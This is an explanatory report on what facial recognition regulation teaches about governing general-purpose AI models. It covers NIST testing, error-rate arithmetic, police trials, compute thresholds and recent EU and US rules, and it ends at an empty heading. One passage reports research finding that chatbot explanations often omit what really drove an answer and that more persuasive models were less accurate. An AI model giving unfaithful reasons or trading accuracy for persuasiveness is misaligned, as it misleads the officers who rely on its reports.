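# What a decade of facial recognition regulation teaches about governing general-purpose AI models

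## Facial recognition, general-purpose models and the rules for each

Facial recognition is software that compares pictures of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Police forces, border agencies, shops and phone makers use it, and since the mid-2010s legislators, courts and regulators have tried most of their tools on it, from public testing to outright bans. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer, and so are the rules for them. Several of those rules took effect only in 2025 or 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Facial recognition regulation has a longer record, but whether its lessons apply to general-purpose models depends on how alike the two technologies are.

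### From a photograph to a match

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in an image, then straightens, crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. Pores and single hairs are lost at that size, which is one reason human examiners prefer to work from the original. The feature extractor, now a deep neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. The comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1.

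The hard part is getting the network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as lighting, age or the angle of the head. Developers do this by training it on huge numbers of photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest version, in which training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score for two pictures of the same person and lower it for pictures of two different people. After enough rounds the network can compare faces that were never in the training data.

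No two photographs of a face are identical, so someone has to choose a match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. With a higher threshold, the system wrongly reports fewer strangers but misses more genuine matches. Some British police systems use 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That figure is a point on the developer's scale and does not mean a 60% chance that the match is right.

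### One comparison or millions

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Face identification compares one face with a stored set of faces, called a gallery, to find out whose it is. A casino does this when it checks a customer's face against pictures of people it has barred.

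Searching a database produces many more false matches than checking one face against one photograph at the same threshold. Suppose the threshold lets through one false match in every million comparisons between strangers. A passport gate would then accept one impostor in a million attempts. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, so a single search of all of them would return about sixteen strangers. Accuracy is also very high for posed photographs but, as the National Academies put it, "falls off sharply" for pictures taken in less controlled conditions.

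Facial recognition can identify people live or retrospectively. In live facial recognition, police might park a van with cameras on a high street and compare everyone who passes with a watchlist, the set of faces they are looking for. When a face scores above the similarity threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do. It deletes the images of people who don't match anyone on the list. Retrospective facial recognition happens afterwards. A detective might search a still from a shop's security camera against custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces, and an operator checks them. Some British forces also have a phone app that falls between the two, which lets officers photograph and identify a person who can't or won't give a name.

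### Who makes it, who uses it and whom it touches

The developer makes the algorithm. UK police forces mostly use software from private companies, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. The deployer uses the algorithm, as the Metropolitan Police do in London and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did in its American shops. The technology also affects the person the deployer is looking for and, with live systems, everyone else who walks past the camera. Nearly everyone scanned by live police cameras was somebody the police had no interest in. The cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and the Metropolitan Police, the UK's largest user of the technology, counted 2,077 alerts in 2024–25.

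The kind of search affects who is harmed by a false match. A false match from a live camera can get a passer-by stopped, while one from a retrospective search can implicate anyone whose picture is in the gallery, even someone who was never near the scene. The Federation of American Scientists recounts the case of a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

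It is often hard to say whether the developer or the deployer is at fault. Developers rarely train their networks on images from the places where customers will use them. Deployers choose the photograph, the gallery to search and the response to a match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Nobody could have expected an algorithm to do well with that picture, and the police arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. A regulator who examined only the software would have missed much of what went wrong.

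### Enthusiasm, restriction, expansion

One important law came early. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, as Built In, a technology news site, notes in its survey of state rules. Most of the other landmarks fall between 2014 and 2026:

- 2014: Facebook researchers train a deep neural network on photographs of 4,030 people, with such good results that most of the industry later adopts the method.
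- 2018: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru publish *Gender Shades*, which documents uneven accuracy by sex and skin type in commercial software that classifies faces by gender.
- 2019: San Francisco bans its own government from using facial recognition.
- 2020: the Court of Appeal in London rules for Ed Bridges, who had challenged live facial recognition by South Wales Police.
- 2020: large technology companies suspend or end sales to police.
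- 2023: the US Federal Trade Commission bars Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years.
- 2024: the European Union adopts its AI Act, which forbids police to use real-time identification in public places outside narrow exceptions.
- October 2025: the Metropolitan Police start using fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London.
- January 2026: the UK's Home Office announces 40 more live facial recognition vans.
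- November 2026: the Home Office promises a specific law and an independent watchdog.

The restrictions of 2018 to 2020 followed years of growing criticism. In *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, Öge and Quintin (2025) analysed more than 4,000 articles that five newspapers and news agencies published between 2000 and 2020. Until 2009 the coverage treated facial recognition mainly as a security tool. Worries about bias and transparency grew from 2010, and ethical objections dominated from 2017, though groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union had raised them as early as the 2000s. Öge and Quintin conclude that regulation came late partly because governments and big technology firms had not yet taken up campaigners' concerns. That is plausible, but a study of newspaper coverage can't show that the coverage caused any of the bans.

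The use of facial recognition then grew again, this time alongside the new rules. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had live facial recognition. Liberty, the campaign group that represented Bridges, complains in *Facial Recognition* that every force in the country now uses some form of the technology, despite the victory in court. In the United States, about a tenth of police departments use it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses it to establish people's immigration status.

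The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) shows both tendencies. It promises a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and it advertises £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. The money came before the new rules, which depend on the Police Reform Bill. That was still a bill on 18 November, when EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) appeared.

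### Models without a fixed task

A general-purpose model is one that people can instruct to do many tasks it wasn't separately built for. The legal definition comes from the EU AI Act, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The Act covers models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (roughly, by predicting missing pieces of the data instead of learning from human labels). Such a model must also be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer brings it to market, and other companies must be able to build it into their own products.

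Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so California's law uses training computation as a rough proxy, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues, using published estimates, placed both below the threshold as of July 2026.

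A face search's errors are easier to count than a chatbot's. When a detective uploads a still, the software returns some faces, and a tester who knows who is in the still can count the errors. When a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint to a landlord, thousands of different letters would do, and the bad ones are bad in different ways. One might cite a law that doesn't exist, and another might concede the tenant's case. If the tenant asks an agent (a model that carries out a job over many steps with software tools) to find a new flat, it may read listings, email landlords and pay a deposit, in a sequence that nobody set in advance. The next user may ask the same model for computer code or advice about a rash.

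This matters for law because a city council can forbid its police to search faces, and an inspector will know roughly what to look for, but no one can sensibly forbid "answering requests". Schwab and colleagues add that training fixes a model's abilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single product reveals them all. An ability to help with a biological weapon would be one example.

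Still, the contrast is easy to overstate. The tool that led to Gatlin's arrest had one task, with a right answer, and much of the fault lay in how the police used it. Rules about use, such as requiring corroborating evidence, never depended on what else the software could do, so one can fairly argue that the lessons carry over. Many legislators also seem to favor rules about use. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the United States and China, prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. But such rules usually apply only after someone has misused the model, which may be too late for the gravest risks.

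### The rules that now apply to general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers remains politically fragile.

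California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register by then, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier-model law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

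Federal arrangements in the United States are looser. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), led to a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to models before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

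Besides relying on voluntary access, the government can impose export controls. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-model rules, notes that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do some of the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

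Most of these instruments place duties on the developer, above all to assess risks and publish a safety plan. The best-known rules on facial recognition bind the deployer, such as a police force, a city department or a chain of shops. Anyone who wants to apply a rule from one field to the other therefore needs to know which actions by governments, courts and companies changed who used facial recognition or how they used it. They also need to know which of those actions would still work on a model that has no fixed task to measure or forbid.

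## How to judge whether a rule worked and whether it can be reused

A strict law on facial recognition may not change how anyone uses the technology. To judge whether a rule worked, an evaluator can first look at what happened to deployment, then ask what to compare it with, who reported the result and how long the change lasted. Whether the same rule could govern general-purpose models is a separate question, because the rule may depend on features of facial recognition that those models lack.

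### What happened to deployment

After a rule takes effect, the use it addresses can go one of four ways:

- The use stops. Milan's Linate Airport let passengers board by face scan until Italy's data protection authorities suspended the system for lack of safeguards, as CEPA's *How Safe Is Your Face* recounts.
- The use continues under conditions. The EU's restriction on police use belongs here. Tracol, in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies by Law Enforcement Authorities*, describes it as a partial ban with many broad exceptions.
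- The use moves to another agency, supplier or tool, which is called displacement. American cities can't bind federal authorities, so a federal agent may still run a search that the local police may not.
- Nothing changes. A council can ban software that its police never had, and compliance will be perfect.

Which of these counts as success depends on the rule's aim. If a law was meant to make police searches more careful, it hasn't failed just because the searches continue.

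Displacement is the easiest to miss because the regulated activity does stop. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which produced crops with similar commercial traits and possibly greater risks. Counting only recombinant crops would have made the law look successful.

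A city with a rule is better compared with a similar city without one than with itself a year earlier. If a city's police run fewer face searches in the year after a ban, the ban may not be the reason. Large technology companies suspended or ended sales to police in 2020, so searches may have fallen just as much in cities with no ban.

Police forces, suppliers and campaigners all have reasons to count selectively, and even records kept in good faith can mislead. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, analysed nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force. Control-room staff had flagged some of them for mental ill health, drugs or alcohol. Flagged logs were often about prank calls or traffic incidents, while some unflagged ones contained references to a mental health condition or self-harm. Staff may have known things that were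 not in the logs, but police also told the researchers that call handlers apply the flags unevenly under pressure. A count of those flags, used to judge a policy, would therefore partly reflect how busy the control room was.

Some changes don't last. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event* reported in 2023 that some American localities had already rolled back their rules. An evaluation in a ban's first year would have missed these reversals.

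### What a rule depends on

Six features made facial recognition easier to regulate. General-purpose models lack most of them, at least until someone gives the model a fixed job.

| Feature | Police face search | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Present: find out whose face this is | Missing until a deployer sets one |
| A known right answer | Present when the tester knows who is in the picture | Missing for most written answers |
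| A visible deployer | Present for a camera van, weaker for a search at a desk | Often missing, since any employee can open a chatbot |
| A product separable from others | Usually present: a force can drop it and keep its other software | Often missing, since companies build the model into other products |
| Few uses | Present | Missing |
| Stable behaviour between versions | Partial: versions differ, but a tester can repeat the same test | Missing: an update can change behaviour in tasks nobody retests |

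No rule needs all six features. A ban on police face searches needs a visible deployer and a use an inspector can recognise, but nobody has to measure accuracy. An accuracy standard needs a defined task with a right answer. A purchasing rule needs a product the buyer can refuse without giving up everything else. Anyone who wants to reuse a rule should work out which features it relied on the first time.

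Separability also affects who is liable when a product causes harm. Wang and colleagues explain that in American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. Courts can apply that test when they can tell the component from the product. Once a company has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own examples), it is much harder to tell whether a behaviour came from the supplier or the company.

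### Why narrow tools were easier to check

Police guidance on AI sets the goals of accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that these goals were achievable only because the tools were narrow.

Their argument starts with accuracy because much of the rest depends on it. To build a narrow tool, a developer must define the task and collect examples labeled with the right answers. Training then reduces the gap between the tool's answers and the right ones, so measuring an error rate takes little extra work. By contrast, a summary of a witness statement has no single right version. Even if every sentence in it is true, the summary can mislead because the model left out an important detail.

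A tester can look for bias in facial recognition by comparing error rates for women and men, or for different ethnic groups. In free text, bias may lie in word choice. A model might call one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", and somebody would have to read thousands of reports closely to notice. Relins and Birks also cite experiments in which models passed direct tests for prejudice but still associated race with criminality in indirect ones.

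An analyst can explain a narrow tool's output by changing one input at a time and seeing how the score changes. A chatbot will readily explain its answers, but research that Relins and Birks review found that these explanations often leave out what determined the answer. An officer who reads a chatbot's risk summary can't tell whether the reasons in it are the real ones.

Accountability suffers for a similar reason. An officer can easily see that a match score is something to weigh, but a fluent report reads like a colleague's finished work, and checking it properly can mean redoing the work. Persuasiveness is a poor guide to quality. In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

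Narrow tools were also slow and expensive to build, so auditors could keep up with the small number that existed. A new use of a general-purpose model takes about as much effort as writing a prompt. Relins and Birks therefore want police to prefer narrow tools where they are viable, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models. The pause would end once researchers had methods and findings good enough to describe how the models behave in particular police tasks. An independent body with power to refuse or suspend a deployment would decide when this condition was met.

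### A general-purpose model with one fixed job

The argument holds well for summaries, intelligence reports and open-ended advice, but it is weaker when a deployer gives the model one task and a short list of permitted answers. Relins and Birks' own study of the incident logs is the best evidence for this.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3, a small model by 2026 standards, to look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model labelled each piece of text five times for each indicator. The researchers combined the labels and checked a sample of 250 pieces by hand. When the combined label was "no evidence", the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time for every indicator. Labels of "strong evidence" for substance misuse were much less reliable, with 18 of the 34 checked being overstated or irrelevant. The model also mistook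 hotel stays for homelessness. By its raw labels, 9.7% of incidents showed signs of homelessness, but the corrected estimate was 2.9%.

According to the argument, general-purpose models rule out these kinds of measurement. Relins and Birks used them to conclude that, after a lot of correction, the method gives defensible estimates for a whole police area, but that nobody should use it to make decisions about individuals. With fixed labels, one could also compare error rates between groups, as testers do for facial recognition.

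Relins and Birks recommend that regulation should follow "the model, not the wrapper", meaning that a tool built on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose, however narrow it looks. The wrapper's large effect on accuracy is a problem for that recommendation. The wrapper had less effect on explainability, though, and the results apply only to one version of the model, one set of prompts and one police force. A single reviewer supplied the answers treated as correct, some of which were matters of judgement. The task also stays fixed only if staff can't type in other requests.

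The study also suggests how police could gather some evidence during the proposed pause. Relins and Birks say each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which seems impossible if operational use has to wait for that evidence. But they tested their model on old logs in a secure research environment, and no officer acted on the output. Police could learn a good deal from similar tests during a pause. They would learn less about how officers respond to persuasive but wrong advice, because studying that would require trials with officers.

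### Who gets a hearing

Öge and Quintin, whose newspaper study found that early warnings about facial recognition went largely unheeded, draw a lesson that depends less on the technology. They want governments to include campaigners and affected communities in rule-making from the start, treat AI as a social issue as well as a security tool, and make transparency a minimum international standard. Their example is San Francisco, where they argue that campaigners made the Board of Supervisors' 2019 ban possible by recasting facial recognition as a question of civil liberties and racial justice.

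This lesson applies easily to chatbots because a government can consult the same groups about them. But a newspaper study can't show that earlier consultation would have produced better rules.

The transparency proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Öge and Quintin want standard documents that cover a system's training data, intended use, testing methods, known risks and deployment contexts. Intended use is easy to state for a face search system, but the developer of a general-purpose model can say little more than that it has many uses. Wang and colleagues find the same mismatch in a New Mexico bill that would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs, a requirement that suits a credit score better than a chatbot. A deployer could still publish what it uses a model for, which may be more informative than the developer's document.

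### The use, the deployed system or the model

A rule can apply to a use, such as identifying a suspect or screening tenants, whatever software is used. It can apply to a deployed system, meaning the model with its interface, instructions, filters and access to data. Or it can apply to the model itself, before anyone has decided what to do with it. The choice matters a great deal for a general-purpose model but makes little practical difference for facial recognition, where a ban on the software and a ban on searching faces cover nearly the same activity.

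Wang and colleagues agree with Relins and Birks about how general-purpose models differ, but think law should generally regulate uses and consequences. The same model can raise concerns about discrimination when it helps choose tenants, unsuitable material when it writes children's stories, and security flaws when it writes computer code. Many of these areas already have their own laws and specialists. A single rule for the model covering all these uses would have to leave out most of what makes each one risky. Rules about uses are also harder to evade in the way the seed producers did.

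They allow exceptions under three conditions: rules about use are demonstrably impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of intervening outweigh the drawbacks. Their main example for general-purpose models is help with biological weapons. They also mention bans on facial recognition as a possible case.

The exceptions may be larger than they sound. A rule about use covers little while a developer keeps a model to itself, yet a dangerous model could be stolen or misused inside the company. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may reach models that a company never releases to the public. Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument for everyday harms, such as a bad tenant check. But for irreversible harms, someone has to examine the model beforehand, and the law needs a way to decide which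 models to examine.

### Computing power as a substitute for the task

The usual way to decide which models a rule covers is to count the arithmetic used to train them. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. When the European Commission published that figure, the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

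A compute threshold is attractive because nobody has to agree what the model is for. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers also plan their computing in advance, so they should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists outside estimates of 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Meta's Llama 3 70B, just under the EU threshold, and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Google's Gemini 1.5, well over it.

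The main objection is that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can compensate with more computation when it is used. The second model would fall well below the EU threshold. Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning or expanding an existing model, or by reusing its parts. Gupta and colleagues add that small models can beat large ones at particular tasks, citing a model with 170 million parameters that outlined objects in pictures more accurately than one with 3 billion. That is a single narrow task, though, and it doesn't show that small models are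 as capable in general.

A training-compute threshold meant to pick out a few exceptional models may also end up covering many ordinary ones as computation grows. The training computation of leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, it grows about thirtyfold in two and a half years. The EU's threshold was about that old when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass it.

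Defenders reply that the threshold is only used to choose which models to examine more closely. The EU AI Act describes the figure as initial, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability tests. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Ansari, though critical, accepts thresholds as a first screen.

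Letting developers contest the label is a good answer to the worry about catching too many models. It is a less convincing answer for models that fall below the threshold but should be covered, because somebody has to notice them. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Regulators also rely on the developers' own figures.

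The reply also depends on the Commission keeping the threshold up to date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

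Researchers remain divided over which measure to use. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that training computation is easy to measure but may be a poor indicator of risk, while figures on actual use are a better indicator but hard to collect. It suggests combining computation with the results of evaluations. A regulator could then exempt a large model that tests showed to be harmless, provided the tests were reliable.

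## Testing face recognition algorithms

Governments were testing face recognition software long before they passed laws about it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory with no regulatory powers, runs the best-known test. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, the programme dates to 1994, is voluntary and is open to developers anywhere.

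### How NIST runs the test

A developer sends NIST its algorithm, packaged to fit a standard interface, and NIST runs it on a set of photographs. The developer never sees the photographs, so it can't easily raise its score by tuning the software to them. NIST doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. The main set held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people when NIST (2020) described it. The photographs come from visa applications, border crossings and arrests, so apart from clerical errors NIST already knows who is in each one.

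NIST publishes the results under the developers' names, using the same measures for everyone. Developers can submit a new version every four months, according to NIST. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms by spring 2026. In October NIST began requiring newcomers to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum score in the one-to-one test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

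### Four error rates

An algorithm can wrongly match photographs of two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* defines a rate for each mistake, first for single comparisons and then for searches. In the formulas, T is the match threshold and N is the number of photographs in the gallery.

- **False match rate (FMR)** = comparisons of two different people that score T or more ÷ all comparisons of two different people
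- **False non-match rate (FNMR)** = comparisons of the same person that score below T ÷ all comparisons of the same person
- **False positive identification rate (FPIR)** = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at T or more ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery
- **False negative identification rate (FNIR)** = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right entry at T or more ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

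The detection rate that police quote is 1 − FNIR. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, then FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)<sup>N</sup>, which is close to N × FMR when the result is small. So a system that wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 makes about one false match in 60 million comparisons. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure search error rates directly.

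### A day with a police camera

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the UK National Physical Laboratory's test of the NEC software used by two British police forces. With a watchlist of 10,000, the software detected 89% of the wanted people and wrongly flagged 1 in 6,000 of everyone else. At those rates, if 50,000 people walked past a police camera in a day and 20 of them were on the watchlist, the system would detect about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 8 other people.

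- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.89 = 17.8
- Wrong alerts: 49,980 ÷ 6,000 = 8.3

Officers would get about 26 alerts, and almost a third would be wrong. A police force that says its cameras misidentify 1 person in 6,000 and a campaigner who says a third of the alerts are mistakes would both be telling the truth. The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many wanted people turn up. If only two did, more than 80% of the alerts would be wrong, with the same software and crowd.

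A smaller watchlist reduces wrong alerts. With 1,000 faces, the laboratory's estimate falls to 1 in 60,000, or about one wrong alert in the whole day. A higher threshold also reduces wrong alerts, but it misses more wanted people. The table applies the laboratory's rates at different thresholds to the same imaginary crowd. The detection rate at a threshold of 0.60 is 85% in the table, rather than 89%, because these runs used stricter rules about which faces were clear enough to compare.

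| Threshold | Detection rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 18.8 | 32 | 63% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 17.6 | 13 | 43% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17.0 | 7 | 29% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 16.4 | about 2 | about 11% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 15.8 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 11% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 avoids about five wrong alerts and misses less than one additional wanted person. Lowering it to 0.56 instead finds about two more wanted people, but officers would also stop or scrutinise some 25 more people by mistake. Testing can't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on who is on the watchlist and what happens to someone after a wrong alert.

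### How solid the police figures are

In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 405 people past the cameras during five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were teenage police cadets. Together they walked past about 4,000 times, and had a barcode scanned after each pass so that the testers knew who had been in view and when.

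The police weren't looking for any of these people. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against its own watchlists. It measured detection with a list that included the participants' photographs, and false alerts with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups. A list that long produces more errors to study. The laboratory then divided the false positive rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 faces.

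The figure of 1 in 6,000 is a rough estimate because it rests on twelve false alerts, all involving the same seven people. Even if the twelve had been independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 11,000. The 89% detection rate also reflects some tuning, since the laboratory loosened the rules on face quality for the London recordings after its first runs. Test conditions were favourable too, as the weather was sunny, the reference photographs were at most a day or two old, and participants had been told not to look down at their phones. Still, the software had clearly improved since trials of earlier versions, when the detection rate was about 72% and 1 in 1,000 people triggered a false alert.

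The laboratory called the system equitable at a threshold of 0.60, meaning that it found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups or between men and women. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a test with few errors will rarely show a significant difference. None of the seven people with false alerts was white, although white participants made 45% of the walks. The system detected Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, a gap that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. At a threshold of 0.56, the system made enough errors to show a pattern, and 22 of the 33 people it wrongly matched were Black.

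Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British campaign group, reasonably objected that fairness would then depend on the settings police chose. The choice of threshold later became a separate dispute for the UK's police database. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports the laboratory's test of that database's algorithm.

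### From *Gender Shades* to the 2019 NIST report

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, did much to raise public concern about unequal error rates. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The software classified each person as a man or a woman. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

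A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had rebalanced its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

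This comparison is some of the best evidence that publishing a bad result makes a developer fix the problem, since the companies named in 2018 did much better than Amazon and Kairos, which weren't named. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos a year earlier, and they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew by then what kind of photographs to expect.

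Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising them. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people were citing studies of sex-guessing algorithms against face recognition algorithms, which the studies hadn't tested. For their report, they tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

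In the tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In visa-style photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, they were most common for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

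Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matters, though the study didn't investigate causes. Some of the most accurate search algorithms also showed no detectable gap in false positives. A buyer who cared about fairness could therefore choose a better product if they checked the results for that specific algorithm.

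### The newest figures

Accuracy has kept improving. In NIST's results up to 30 March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing two police photographs missed about 1 genuine match in 500 when set to allow one false match per million comparisons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NIST has found that errors roughly halve every two years. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading products were closer in accuracy by August. A buyer now has less reason to care whether a product ranks first or fifth.

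Differences between groups in false positive rates have proved harder to remove. In NIST data from March 2025, the top algorithm wrongly matched pairs of West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that ratios for small groups are noisy and that mislabelled photographs may be more common in some countries. It also quotes Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading developer, as saying that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times.

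Such ratios need care because they can reflect the makeup of the gallery as well as the algorithm. In one example from NIST's one-to-many results, updated in December 2025, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false positives as searches for Eastern European women. This was partly because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to confuse them. But that would explain a gap of only three or four times, so most of the difference probably comes from the algorithm. The disparities were still there in September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

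A large ratio between two groups' error rates matters less when errors are extremely rare. A phone that accepts one stranger in a billion for one group and two in a billion for another is hardly a civil rights problem. But when police search with poor images, errors are common enough that a large ratio means many more people are wrongly suspected.

### What a laboratory score leaves out

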